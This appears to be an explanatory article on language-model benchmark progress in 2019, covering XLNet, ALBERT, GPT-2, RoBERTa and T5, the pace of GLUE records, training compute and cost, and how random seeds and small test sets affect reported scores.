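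The April record came from distillation, which trains one model to imitate several. For each of four tasks, Liu and colleagues at Microsoft trained three MT-DNN networks and averaged the probabilities they gave to each label. Suppose the three put the chance that a film review is favourable at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. A new network then learns from the target 0.8 as well as from the official label, which simply says "favourable". The softer target carries information about which examples are doubtful. The new network was a single model, yet it beat the Snorkel MeTaL ensemble by half a point. It also did better on tasks for which it had no ensemble to imitate. (The comparison in that paper puts the original MT-DNN at 82.2 instead of 82.7, apparently from a different submission.)

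### XLNet: predicting words in shuffled order

BERT hides some words of a passage and predicts each of them separately. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *XLNet*, illustrate the drawback with the words "New York is a city". Suppose training hides "New" and "York". BERT then maximises

log p(New | is a city) + log p(York | is a city)

The second term ignores "New", although "York" is much easier to predict after it. XLNet predicts the hidden words one after another, and each prediction can use the words already predicted:

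log p(New | is a city) + log p(York | New, is a city)

An ordinary left-to-right language model does this too, but it never uses the words to the right. XLNet avoids this limit by predicting the words of each passage in a random order. Five words have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders. "City" comes before "New" in some and after it in others, so over many passages the network learns to use context from both sides. Only the order of prediction changes, and the network still receives the words' true positions. To save effort, Yang and colleagues had the large model predict only about the last sixth of the words in each order, since those have the most context. XLNet also needs no blank marker, so pretraining looks more like the tasks that follow.

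The idea helped, but less than the table suggests. Trained on the same text as BERT with nearly the same settings, XLNet scored 77.4% on RACE, while the best of three BERT variants scored 75.1%. On SQuAD 2.0 XLNet scored 87.8 F1 to BERT's 85.5, and on film reviews it led by less than half a point. The XLNet that set the records was also trained on about 33 billion word pieces, more than eight times as many as in that comparison.

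### ALBERT: the same weights in every layer

A network with more layers normally has more parameters, and large models were running into the memory limits of the available processors. Lan and colleagues made all the layers of ALBERT use the same weights, so adding a layer adds no parameters.

They also shrank the table that turns words into numbers. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 entries, and each needs as many numbers as the network's layers are wide. At a width of 4,096, that comes to about 123 million parameters. ALBERT stores only 128 numbers per entry and then uses a second, small table to expand them to the full width:

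30,000 × 128 + 128 × 4,096 ≈ 4.4 million

With both changes, a version of ALBERT with the same depth and width as the larger BERT has 18 million parameters instead of 334 million. Sharing parameters lowered a small ALBERT's average over five tests from 81.6 to 80.1, but it also gave Lan and colleagues room to widen the network. Their record-setting design is four times as wide as the larger BERT but has only 70% as many parameters.

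ALBERT's name, short for "A Lite BERT", is somewhat misleading. Its layers share the same weights, but each layer must still be computed, and this wide version processed training text about three times more slowly than the larger BERT. Given about the same training time, it still averaged 88.7 against BERT's 87.2. Yang and colleagues later left ALBERT out of their comparisons, saying its extra computation made it difficult to draw conclusions.

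ALBERT also replaced BERT's next-sentence prediction task. In BERT's task, the false examples paired text from different documents, so a network could spot them by topic. ALBERT is given two consecutive passages and has to predict whether their order has been swapped. A network trained on BERT's task scored 52% on ALBERT's, hardly better than guessing. Training on ALBERT's task instead of BERT's raised RACE accuracy by 1.7 points.

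Part of ALBERT's lead came from combining models. On SQuAD 2.0, the best single ALBERT model scored 90.9 F1, equal to the previous record, which an ensemble had set. An ALBERT ensemble scored 92.2. Lan and colleagues chose among 6 to 17 saved versions of the network for their ensembles, depending on the task.

The other September record on GLUE came from a new way of fine-tuning RoBERTa, without new pretraining. *FreeLB* (2019) describes the method, which slightly alters the model's word vectors during fine-tuning, in directions chosen to cause errors, so that the model learns to tolerate small changes. This raised the overall score from 88.5 to 88.8. ALBERT's table almost certainly lists the same system under the name Adv-RoBERTa, also with a score of 88.8.

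### GPT-2 and a different kind of test

GPT-2, the most widely discussed language model of early 2019, isn't in the table. OpenAI presented it in February. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues kept GPT's basic design and trained four versions, the largest with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, about thirteen times as many as GPT. For training text, they collected web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three points of approval. Removing duplicates and all Wikipedia pages left about 8 million documents.

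They then tested GPT-2 without any fine-tuning. On language-modelling datasets, the usual score is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p(each word | the words before it))

Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. GPT-2 set records on seven of eight language modeling datasets. On LAMBADA, where models predict the last word of a passage from a long context, it cut the record perplexity from 99.8 to 8.6. The exception was the One Billion Word Benchmark, whose sentences are in random order. GPT-2 scored 42.2 there, against a record of 21.8.

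Sebastian Ruder's newsletter *GPT-2, Sequence generation in arbitrary order* (2019) advised readers to take GPT-2's records "with a large portion of salt", because the earlier record holders had generally trained only on each dataset's own text. Some of those datasets contain just one or two million words, so the results reflect differences in training data as much as differences between models. GPT-2 was also at a disadvantage, because it had not been trained on each dataset's peculiar formatting.

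GPT-2's results on other tasks were uneven. CoQA consists of conversations about a document, with questions such as "Why?" that make sense only after the previous answer. Given the document and the conversation so far, GPT-2 scored 55 F1, which equalled or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples. A fine-tuned system built on BERT was close to the human score of 89. When Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" after news articles to prompt summaries, the summaries scored barely above three random sentences from the article. On French-to-English translation, GPT-2 was far behind the best system that had learned without translated examples. Radford and colleagues wrote that this kind of performance was still far from usable in practice.

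OpenAI at first published only the smallest version of GPT-2, citing the risk that people would use the full model to generate fake news or impersonate others. Ruder argued that withholding the full model kept well-meaning researchers from building defences and checking how serious the risk was. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

Radford and colleagues did not enter GPT-2 in GLUE, mainly because the competing systems were fine-tuned and they wanted to find out what a model could do without fine-tuning. They planned to try GLUE later but, given BERT's results, doubted that more data and parameters would make up for reading in only one direction. Other teams could not easily enter GPT-2 either, because the version available in February was the size of the original GPT, which had scored 72.8 on GLUE. By the time the full model came out, the record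 was above 89.

### How far apart the records were

Seven of the GLUE scores in the table were certainly higher than every earlier score in these papers: 82.7, 83.7, 83.9, 88.4, 88.5, 88.8 and 89.4. They span 217 days, from 25 February to the end of September, with an average gap of about 36 days. If all four doubtful cases were records too, the average gap was about 22 days. "A new record every month" is therefore a fair description of GLUE in 2019. It also fits RACE from June to September, when four records fell.

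The sizes of the steps differed greatly, however.

| New GLUE record | Days since the one before | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 83.7 | 35 | 1.0 |
| 83.9 | 53 | 0.2 |
| 88.4 | About 40 | 4.5 |
| 88.5 | About 20 | 0.1 |
| 88.8 | 53 | 0.3 |
| 89.4 | Up to 14 | 0.6 |

About half of the year's gain up to September came in the six weeks after 24 May. A jump on the small pronoun task WNLI accounted for 2.8 of those 4.5 points, and the other eight tasks together accounted for 1.7. Three of the seven records improved the score by 0.3 points or less. Counting records gives RoBERTa's 0.1-point gain the same weight as XLNet's 4.5-point gain.

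The records on different benchmarks were also not independent. From June on, nearly every row in the large table is for XLNet, RoBERTa, ALBERT or a system built on one of them. ALBERT's three records in September are one event, as were BERT's eleven in 2018.

### How long the benchmarks lasted

Solving new benchmarks took much longer. In the table below, a benchmark reaches parity at the first known score above the human baseline.

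| Benchmark | Released | Human baseline | Passed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | April 2017 | 73.3 | First half of 2019 | About two years |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 87.1 | Between 24 May and early July 2019 | 13 to 15 months |
| SQuAD 2.0 | June 2018 | 89.5 F1 | By 25 July 2019 | At most 13 months |

When systems first beat people on SQuAD 2.0 depends on what counts as beating them. The official leaderboard lists human scores of 86.831 on exact match and 89.452 on F1. In July, RoBERTa was above the human F1 score but one hundredth of a point below on exact match, while XLNet with the SG-Net Verifier was above on both. A BERT-based ensemble from Harbin Institute of Technology and the company iFLYTEK appears to have narrowly beaten the human scores as early as March, which would shorten the time from the test's release to nine months. In May, Nangia and Bowman still described BERT-based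 systems as extremely close to human performance on this test.

Systems matched people on three well-known benchmarks within about half a year, and all three benchmarks were at least nine months old by then. Even this sample favors the systems, since these tests are famous partly because systems beat them. On SuperGLUE, the one prominent successor released during 2019, people were still ahead at the end of the year. Passing the human baseline also left room for improvement. ALBERT's 89.4% on RACE was five points below the ceiling estimated by the dataset's creators, and on GLUE it still trailed people on five of the nine tasks.

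The best GLUE score on 1 April 2019 was 83.7, still below the human score, and Wang and colleagues did not publish SuperGLUE until May. At least one later account wrongly says that systems passed the human scores on both benchmarks in March. The error may come from confusion with SQuAD 2.0.

### Beyond the famous benchmarks

GLUE, SQuAD and RACE were a tiny part of the field. Ott and colleagues gathered results up to mid-2021 for 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision, covering 947 tasks. To compare gains across benchmarks with different scoring rules, they divided each gain by the total progress on that benchmark:

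r = (new record − previous record) / (latest record − first result)

If we take 70.0 as the first GLUE result and ALBERT's 89.4 as the latest, the record rose by 19.4 points. BERT raised it from 72.8 to 80.5, so its r is 7.7 / 19.4 ≈ 0.40. XLNet, which raised the record from 83.9, has an r of 0.23, and RoBERTa's is about 0.005. These values shrink as later systems raise the record, so r works better for looking back than for judging a new result.

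In language processing, Ott and colleagues found mostly modest gains before 2018 and a "slight" clustering of large ones in 2018 and 2019, weaker than GLUE alone would suggest. They also found that from 2019 on, many language benchmarks had no new records or no new results at all. A few leaderboards, meanwhile, changed every few weeks.

One analysis covered 1,079 record histories, each with at least five records over at least a year. Steady growth fitted 460 of them best, 378 rose early and then levelled off, and 241 stayed nearly flat before a late jump. Only about a third showed the quick approach to a ceiling that people associate with this period. These figures include computer vision, and the five-record minimum excludes the many benchmarks that few teams tried.

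The data are incomplete. Ott and colleagues checked 365 papers by hand and estimated that their source, Papers With Code, contained about a third of all record results. Only 14 of the 365 papers reported a new record, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to nearly three fifths. Missing records make histories look flatter and jumps look larger than they were.

In 2020, 432 language benchmarks in the collection had at least one new result. With hundreds of benchmarks in use, someone was probably setting a record nearly every day, so a claim that records fell monthly is informative only if it names the benchmark. Records did fall monthly on GLUE in 2019, but the typical one raised the top score by less than a point.

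## What drove the pace: computation, data, shared models and tuning

By the end of September 2019, the GLUE record was nearly nine points above the score BERT had reached a year earlier. Most of the papers behind the records presented a new method, such as predicting words in shuffled order or using the same weights in every layer. But over the same year, some of the leading teams also trained for much longer and on about ten times as much text, other teams could download the resulting networks, and teams generally got better at tuning systems for the GLUE tests. A typical record-setting system combined several of these changes, so it is hard to say how much each one contributed.

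### More computation and more text

Training computation is the number of additions and multiplications a computer performs to train a network. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated it for 123 notable systems from all areas of machine learning. Until about 2010, it doubled roughly every 20 months, in line with the improvement of computer chips, which is growth by a factor of about 1.5 a year. From 2010 to 2022 it doubled about every six months, or grew by a factor of about 4 a year.

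People in 2019 usually quoted a higher figure from Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, who had estimated from 15 systems that computation doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than elevenfold a year. Sevilla and colleagues think this estimate mixed two trends. Computation for ordinary systems doubled every 5.7 months, while computation for a few very large ones, which appeared from late 2015 on and came mostly from big companies, started much higher and doubled about every 10 months. However, they had only 16 systems in the second group and say they are not confident that the two trends are distinct.

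Language models had also been growing, with parameter counts doubling every four to eight months between 2016 and 2018, according to earlier work by some of the same researchers. But of the systems that broke the GLUE record in 2019, XLNet and RoBERTa have about as many parameters as the larger BERT, and ALBERT has fewer. XLNet and RoBERTa used their extra computation to process more text.

Aßenmacher and Heumann tried to put the resources behind each system in one table. They measured computation in petaflop/s-days, where one unit is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day. Few teams reported a figure, so they estimated it from the hardware, assuming that the processors worked at a third of their top speed. For XLNet, which used 128 of Google's Cloud TPU devices for two and a half days, this gives

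128 devices × 0.42 petaflop/s × 2.5 days × 1/3 = 44.8

| System | Parameters | Pretraining text | Hardware and time | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 117 million | Under 13 GB | 8 graphics processors, 30 days | 0.96 |
| BERT (larger version) | 340 million | 13 GB | 16 Cloud TPUs, 4 days | 3.84 or 8.96 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 40 GB | 8 Cloud TPUs, 7 days | 7.84 |
| XLNet | 340 million | 126 GB | 128 Cloud TPUs, 2.5 days | 44.8 |
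| RoBERTa, short run | 360 million | 16 GB | 1,024 graphics processors, 1 day | 4.78 |
| RoBERTa, full run | 360 million | 160 GB | Time not stated | Unknown |

BERT has two computation figures because it is unclear which generation of TPU Google used. XLNet came eight months after BERT and took at least five times as much computation on either figure. The general trend would predict growth of about 2.6 times over that time.

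The estimates are rough. The table lists about the same computation for RoBERTa's short run as for BERT, although the RoBERTa run processed at least three times as much text with a network of the same size. A likely reason is that Facebook used faster, less precise arithmetic, which the estimate doesn't seem to account for.

The 13 GB and 16 GB datasets in the table contain essentially the same text, Wikipedia plus a collection of books, cleaned differently. For RoBERTa's full run, Facebook added 63 million news articles, web pages shared on Reddit, and story-like web texts. XLNet's additions came mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The usual figure for XLNet is 126 GB, but the sizes in the final version of Yang and colleagues' paper add up to 158 GB.

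All this cost money, though less than people thought. Soon after XLNet appeared, an entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that training it had cost $245,000. Synced's *The Staggering Cost of Training SOTA AI Models* found a mistake in the calculation. The XLNet paper mentions 512 chips, and Google rented out devices with four chips each for $8 an hour, so the price was

512 / 4 × $8 × 24 hours × 2.5 days = $61,440

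If "chips" in the paper refers to processor cores, the price halves to $30,720. By a similar calculation, BERT cost about $6,900. These are list prices for one successful run and exclude failed attempts. Google, which took part in the XLNet project, presumably didn't charge its own researchers the full rate. Even the lower price was a lot for most universities to spend on one experiment. Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher in the field, told Synced that his institute in Montreal lacked the infrastructure to run some of the new models.

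### Released networks and public leaderboards

Most teams did not need to spend that much, because they could start from Google's published BERT network. Pretraining the larger version had taken 1,536 device-hours, but fine-tuning it for a task took at most one device-hour. At the hourly price of $4.50 that Synced used for BERT, a team could test a new fine-tuning idea for less than five dollars.

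The teams behind XLNet and RoBERTa also released their networks, and systems built on them soon set new records. Between February and September 2019 there were up to 17 records on GLUE, SQuAD 2.0 and RACE. The three teams that had pretrained a new network (XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT) set seven of them, and groups that had started from another team's network set most of the rest. For example, the Microsoft and Maryland team fine-tuned RoBERTa in a new way and took the GLUE record less than two months after Facebook had set it with RoBERTa itself.

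The training data were less open. GPT, BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT all used the same collection of books, which Aßenmacher and Heumann list as unavailable by 2020. OpenAI never published the text behind GPT-2, and part of XLNet's text was available only for a fee. Other researchers could build on these models but could not repeat their pretraining exactly.

Public leaderboards probably also quickened the pace. They gave every team the same target, and a team that passed it had an obvious headline for its paper. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, and most of these teams would surely have worked on pretraining anyway. Readers also cannot tell from a GLUE score alone whether a gain came from a better method, more text, longer training or combining the predictions of several networks.

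### RoBERTa: the same network, trained differently

The best evidence on this question in 2019 came from the RoBERTa paper. Liu and colleagues at Facebook set out to replicate BERT and measure which of its training choices mattered. They kept the network and the main task of predicting hidden words. They improved the training in stages and tested a single network after each stage, using development sets rather than the withheld test sets. In the table, a sequence is one stretch of training text of up to 512 tokens, and the sequence counts are calculated from the reported training settings.

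| Stage | Text | Sequences processed | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT as published | 13 GB | 256 million | 81.8 | 86.6 | 93.7 |
| New recipe, nearly the same text | 16 GB | 800 million | 87.3 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| Ten times the text | 160 GB | 800 million | 87.7 | 89.3 | 95.6 |
| Three times the training | 160 GB | 2.4 billion | 88.7 | 90.0 | 96.1 |
| Five times the training | 160 GB | 4 billion | 89.4 | 90.2 | 96.4 |

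RoBERTa scored 7.6 points higher than BERT on SQuAD 2.0. The new recipe accounts for 5.5 of those points, the extra text for 0.4 and the longer training for 1.7. The proportions are similar on MNLI, GLUE's large entailment task, where the recipe accounts for 2.4 of the 3.6 points gained. RoBERTa used the same network as BERT and nearly the same pretraining task, yet it scored higher than XLNet as first published. Liu and colleagues wrote that their findings "raise questions about the source of recently reported improvements."

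It would be natural to conclude that the recipe did most of the work. But "recipe" covers a lot here, including more training. BERT's training took a million steps with 256 sequences in each. RoBERTa's shortest run took 100,000 steps with about 8,000 sequences in each:

BERT: 1,000,000 × 256 = 256 million sequences

RoBERTa: 100,000 × 8,000 = 800 million sequences

So the stage that was meant to hold the data constant also tripled the number of sequences. The sequences were longer, too. Devlin and colleagues had saved time by using sequences of only 128 tokens for the first 90% of BERT's steps, while RoBERTa always used up to 512. Counted in tokens, RoBERTa's short run was nearly ten times as long as BERT's:

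BERT: 256 × (900,000 × 128 + 100,000 × 512) ≈ 43 billion tokens

RoBERTa: 8,000 × 100,000 × 512 ≈ 410 billion tokens

The figure for BERT is uncertain. Devlin and colleagues also describe its training as about 40 passes over the text, which fits only if the sequences were long throughout training. The true ratio is therefore somewhere between three and ten.

Liu and colleagues tested most parts of the recipe separately, using the smaller version of BERT and the same number of sequences as in BERT's own training. That network's published score on SQuAD 2.0 was 76.3 F1. Their reimplementation scored 78.3 before they made any of the changes they were testing, perhaps because they used long sequences throughout and tuned the learning rate. Choosing new words to hide each time a passage came up, instead of reusing a fixed set of choices as BERT had, raised this to 78.7. Dropping next-sentence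 prediction and filling each sequence with running text raised it to 79.1. Using 8,000 sequences per training step, with the total number unchanged, made almost no difference on MNLI (84.6% against 84.7%), and a larger vocabulary was slightly worse on some tasks.

These changes add up to 2.8 points on the smaller network, and two of those points have no clear cause. The larger network gained 5.5 points. The extra training may explain the difference, but larger networks may also benefit more from the same changes. A run of the larger network with the new recipe and BERT's amount of training would have settled this, but Liu and colleagues did not report one.

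### XLNet and RoBERTa on the same text

Yang and colleagues also trained a version of XLNet on BERT's text alone, which gives another comparison for the first stage. It scored 87.8 on SQuAD 2.0 and 88.4 on MNLI, while RoBERTa's short run scored 87.3 and 89.0. XLNet reached similar scores after processing only a third as many sequences, which is some evidence that its design helped it learn more from each one, at least for answering questions about long passages.

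It is less clear that shuffled prediction was the reason. XLNet also uses Transformer-XL, a variant of the Transformer that stores its results for the previous stretch of text and reuses them when processing the next. Yang and colleagues separated the effects of the two changes on a small network. BERT scored 76.3 on SQuAD 2.0. The new architecture scored 79.6 when it still predicted hidden words as BERT does. Adding shuffled prediction raised the score to 81.0 or 81.3, depending on how many words the network had to predict. On this test, the architecture and changes in how the text was fed in contributed about twice as much as shuffled prediction, the idea the paper is known for. On MNLI, shuffled prediction contributed more.

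Small changes to BERT also closed much of the gap with XLNet. Yang and colleagues had compared XLNet with three variants of BERT: the original, one that hid whole words instead of pieces of words, and one without next-sentence prediction. The best of the three scored 85.5 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 81.8 for the published BERT, so 3.7 of the six points between the published BERT and XLNet could be gained without XLNet's main ideas.

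Liu and colleagues had conceded in a footnote that XLNet and other methods might also improve with more tuning. Within months, Yang and colleagues retrained XLNet with RoBERTa's settings, for five and a half days instead of two and a half. Its score on the SQuAD 2.0 development set rose from 88.8 to 90.6, above RoBERTa's 89.4, and its RACE score from 81.7% to 85.4%, above RoBERTa's 83.2%. At the same hourly price, the longer run would have cost about $135,000. The ranking of the two methods in 2019 therefore depended partly on which team had trained most recently.

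### Ensembles, and two unusual GLUE tasks

The comparisons so far are between single networks, but the leaderboard scores that made headlines were mostly from ensembles of several networks. Networks trained with different random choices make somewhat different mistakes, and averaging their outputs cancels out some of those mistakes. Facebook's GLUE entry combined five to seven versions of RoBERTa on each task.

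Aßenmacher and Heumann compared XLNet with BERT to give an impression of how much ensembling might contribute. On the GLUE leaderboard, XLNet's ensemble scored 7.9 points higher than the single BERT model. Between single models on the development sets, the difference was only 3.4 points.

It is probably a good deal smaller than the 4.5 points this suggests, because the two comparisons cover different tasks. The development-set average leaves out WNLI, the small pronoun task, on which XLNet scored 90.4 on the leaderboard and BERT 65.1. That difference of 25.3 points can be removed from the leaderboard comparison too:

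(9 × 7.9 − 25.3) / 8 ≈ 5.7

The leaderboard gap on the same eight tasks is therefore 5.7 points, 2.3 more than the gap between single models. Ensembling does not explain all of those 2.3 points, because XLNet's leaderboard entry also used MT-DNN's method of ranking the candidate sentences on QNLI.

Ranking makes QNLI easier because the system only has to decide whether a sentence is better than the others. The method therefore cannot determine whether a single sentence, considered alone, answers a question. A single RoBERTa network scored 94.7% on the development set with ordinary classification, while a RoBERTa ensemble scored 98.9% on the test set with ranking.

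The change to WNLI was larger. A WNLI item might pair the sentence "The cup did not fit in the box because it was too wide" with "The box was too wide", and the system has to say whether the second follows from the first. When BERT came out, every trained system on the leaderboard scored below 65.1%, the score for always giving the more common answer, and BERT's entry gave that answer every time.

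Liu and colleagues also found the data hard to use in this form. They switched to a version from SuperGLUE that marks the pronoun and the phrase it might refer to. A separate program picked out the other noun phrases in the sentence, and they trained RoBERTa to score the right phrase higher than the wrong ones. Vid Kocijan and colleagues had published this method earlier that year. The method works only on training examples in which the marked phrase is the right one, so Liu and colleagues discarded more than half of a tiny training set. RoBERTa still reached 89.0% on the test.

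Together the two changes were worth about three points of GLUE score. If RoBERTa had scored 94.7 on QNLI and 65.1 on WNLI, its average would have been

88.5 − (98.9 − 94.7) / 9 − (89.0 − 65.1) / 9 ≈ 85.4

This is below the human baseline of 87.1, which RoBERTa officially beat. The figure is a little too low, because an ensemble would have scored slightly above 94.7 on QNLI without ranking. The WNLI method was also legitimate, since the task is meant to test whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. But much of the gain came from researchers' knowledge of how to set up that one task, and readers could not tell this from the leaderboard.

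### T5: changing one thing at a time

Progress had been so fast that it was hard to tell which improvements were most meaningful and how well they worked together, according to Google Research's *Exploring Transfer Learning with T5* (2020). By late 2019, researchers at Google had decided that the field needed a systematic comparison. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues built one standard system, called T5, and changed its parts one by one.

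T5 treats every task as turning one text into another. For translation, its input is "translate English to German: That is good." and its output should be "Das ist gut." For entailment, it should output "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". Raffel and colleagues could therefore use the same network and training procedure for every task. Their baseline had 220 million parameters and learned to fill in missing words in about 34 billion tokens of text, a small part of a 745 GB collection of cleaned web text.

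| Change to the baseline | GLUE | SQuAD (exact match) | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 80.9 | 71.4 |
| Continue a text instead of filling in words | 80.7 | 78.0 | 65.3 |
| Put shuffled words back in order | 73.2 | 67.6 | 58.5 |
| Hide 50% of the words instead of 15% | 81.3 | 79.8 | 70.3 |
| Hide runs of three words on average | 83.5 | 81.8 | 72.5 |
| Web text without cleaning (6.1 TB) | 81.5 | 78.8 | 68.0 |
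| Wikipedia and books only (20 GB) | 83.7 | 82.1 | 73.2 |
| Four times as many training steps | 85.3 | 82.5 | 74.7 |
| Twice the size and twice the steps | 86.2 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
| Four times the size | 85.9 | 83.9 | 78.0 |
| Average of four networks | 84.8 | 83.1 | 71.7 |

Filling in missing words was clearly better than the other two kinds of pretraining task, but the method of choosing which words to hide mostly made little difference. Raffel and colleagues suggested picking whichever method required the least computation and doubted that more research on similar tasks would bring significant gains. Some 2019 papers had presented variations of this kind.

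More computation improved results on every test. Quadrupling it raised GLUE scores by two to three points and SuperGLUE scores by three to seven, depending on how the extra computation was used. Using a larger network helped more than only training for longer. Averaging four separately trained networks added 1.5 points on GLUE, which fits the lower estimate for ensembling above, but almost nothing on SuperGLUE.

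At this amount of training, 20 GB of Wikipedia and books worked as well as 745 GB of web pages or slightly better, and uncleaned web text was worst. The smaller collection's advantage on SuperGLUE came almost entirely from one reading task that draws heavily on fiction, where the share of exactly right answers rose from 26% to 51%. A model does better on texts that resemble its training data, so its benchmark score depends partly on how similar the test texts are to that data.

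To test the effect of running out of text, Raffel and colleagues also trained the network repeatedly on a small part of the web text. With 64 repetitions, the scores barely changed. The SQuAD score fell by about a point with 256 repetitions and by nearly five points with 1,024.

This helps to explain why training RoBERTa on ten times as much text added only 0.4 points. In the shorter training run, the network went over the 16 GB roughly 100 times, which may have done little harm. In a run five times as long, it would have gone over the same text about 500 times, and the repetition might well have begun to lower the score. If so, some of the 1.7 points gained from longer training also depended on having more text. The comparison is loose, since Raffel and colleagues used much smaller samples of text in their experiment.

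Joint training on many tasks, the idea behind MT-DNN, brought no clear benefit in T5. The GLUE score fell to 81.4 when joint training replaced the usual sequence of pretraining and fine-tuning, and rose back to 83.1 when fine-tuning followed it. But this was not a fair test of MT-DNN, because the T5 baseline already combined all the GLUE tasks during fine-tuning, so small tasks such as RTE could benefit from larger ones even in the baseline.

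At the end of the study, Raffel and colleagues combined the methods that had worked and trained a network with 11 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens. The network set records on many benchmarks, including SuperGLUE.

### How far the credit could be divided

Aßenmacher and Heumann concluded in 2020 that they could not say whether architecture or the amount of pretraining resources mattered more, though they thought larger resources explained a substantial part of the recent gains. This seems fair. BERT was clearly undertrained, and more training raised the scores of BERT's design, XLNet and T5. XLNet's advantage over BERT on the same text suggests that design mattered too. The evidence doesn't support a more precise division, such as 70% for resources and 30% for ideas, because the effects depend on one another. Extra text, for instance, helps a network more when it trains for longer.

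Poor reporting made the problem worse. The ULMFiT and GPT-2 papers give no information on hardware. Press reports put GPT-2's hardware at four times the amount in Aßenmacher and Heumann's table. Papers also rarely reported how many trial runs a team had needed to find good settings, although careful tuning turned out to raise scores by several points.

A proper experiment would have meant training each design on both a little text and a lot, for both a short and a long time. Two designs would give eight combinations, and running each five times to average out chance would take 40 runs, costing about $2.5 million at the corrected price of XLNet's original training. The teams that proposed new methods usually made one or two controlled comparisons instead, mostly on BERT's original 13 to 16 GB of text. Aßenmacher and Heumann point out that such a comparison does not show how BERT would have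 done with much more text, and they suggest that anyone claiming one method is better should always state how much text and training time it had.

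## 2019 to 2022: whether a higher score meant a better model

A single comparison of two methods would be unreliable even if both had the same text and training time. Fine-tuning one network twice on the same examples usually produces two different scores, because the new output layer starts with random weights and the examples come in a random order. A leaderboard entry has one score and no record of how many attempts came before it, so in 2019 readers could not tell how much of a small lead was luck.

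### One network, 2,100 runs

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, measured how much chance affects fine-tuning results. They fine-tuned the larger BERT on four GLUE tasks with the same settings, changing only two random seeds. One seed set the starting weights of the output layer, which makes up about 0.0006% of the network, and the other set the order of the training examples. They tried every combination of 25 seeds of each kind on the three small tasks (625 runs per task) and 15 of each kind on SST-2, the larger film-review task (225 runs).

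| Task | Development items | BERT, two published scores | BERT, best run | Standard deviation of the runs | XLNet | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 409 | 88.0 and 90.7 | 91.4 | 6.1 | 89.2 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| RTE | 277 | 70.4 and 70.0 | 77.3 | 6.9 | 83.8 | 86.6 | 89.2 |
| CoLA | 1,043 | 60.6 and 62.1 | 67.6 | 10.1 | 63.6 | 68.0 | 71.4 |
| SST-2 | 873 | 93.2 and 92.5 | 95.1 | 0.3 | 95.6 | 96.4 | 96.9 |

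With the right seeds, BERT beat all three of its successors on MRPC and beat XLNet on CoLA. On RTE, it scored about seven points higher than its published results but stayed well behind the newer models.

The standard deviations exaggerate the problem somewhat. On the three small tasks, some runs failed outright and scored close to what a model would get by always giving the more common answer. Any careful team would notice such a run and discard it. The comparison also favors BERT, because it sets the best of hundreds of BERT runs against newer models that had far fewer tries, and Dodge and colleagues expected those models to improve with the same treatment. All these scores come from development sets, so the best of the 625 runs on RTE came out on top partly by chance on those 277 questions.

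Some seeds were better than others across several tasks. One set of starting weights ranked first on CoLA and RTE, second on MRPC and third on SST-2, which is hard to attribute to chance. A team that tries many seeds can therefore get a truly better network, even though its method is no better than anyone else's.

### The best of many runs

Suppose that one run in ten scores 72 or higher. A team that makes ten runs gets at least one such score with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. More generally, if F(x) is the chance that a single run scores x or less, then

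P(best of n runs is x or less) = F(x)ⁿ

The chance that every run scores below a given value gets smaller with each extra run, so the best score tends to rise. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected best score is 0.56 standard deviations above the average for two runs, 1.54 for ten, and 2.51 for a hundred.

Suppose two teams have equally good methods, each scoring 70 on average with a standard deviation of one point between training runs. The first team trains its network once, so its expected score is 70. The second trains ten times and reports the best run, so its expected score is about 71.5. The second team comes out ahead ten times in eleven, because each of the eleven runs is equally likely to be the highest. Readers who see only the two reported scores would conclude that the second method is better.

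Most teams fine-tuned a separate network for each GLUE task, so they could pick the best of several runs up to nine times. Devlin and colleagues did this with BERT because fine-tuning was sometimes unstable on small datasets. They restarted it several times and kept the network that did best on the development set. Scoring that network on GLUE's hidden test set removed most of the effect of luck on particular development questions, but a network that was better because of a good random seed kept its advantage.

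Dodge and colleagues found that the expected best score was still rising at their largest number of runs. It rose further when they evaluated each network ten times per pass through the data and kept the best version. They recommended reporting the expected best score for each number of runs, which would let readers compare two methods at the same number.

### Too few questions

A finished network's score also depends on which questions happen to be in the test. For a network that gets a share p of all possible questions right, the standard error of its accuracy on n questions is

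√(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a 70% accuracy on 300 questions is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 300) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points. Beating the record by one point on such a test means getting three more answers right. Many papers compared their design choices on RTE's development set, which is about this size. RTE's hidden test set has 3,000 questions, which lowers the standard error to 0.8 points.

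Two systems that answer the same questions allow a somewhat sharper comparison, because a question that both get right, or both get wrong, says nothing about which is better. McNemar's test, the usual test for this situation, uses only the others. If b is the number of questions that only the first system gets right, and c the number that only the second gets right, it computes

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

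and by convention a result above 3.84 counts as significant. Suppose two systems differ on 31 of 300 questions and the first wins 17 to 14, a lead of one point. Then χ² = 9/31 ≈ 0.3, which is nowhere near the threshold. The first system would have to win 21 to 10, a lead of 3.7 points.

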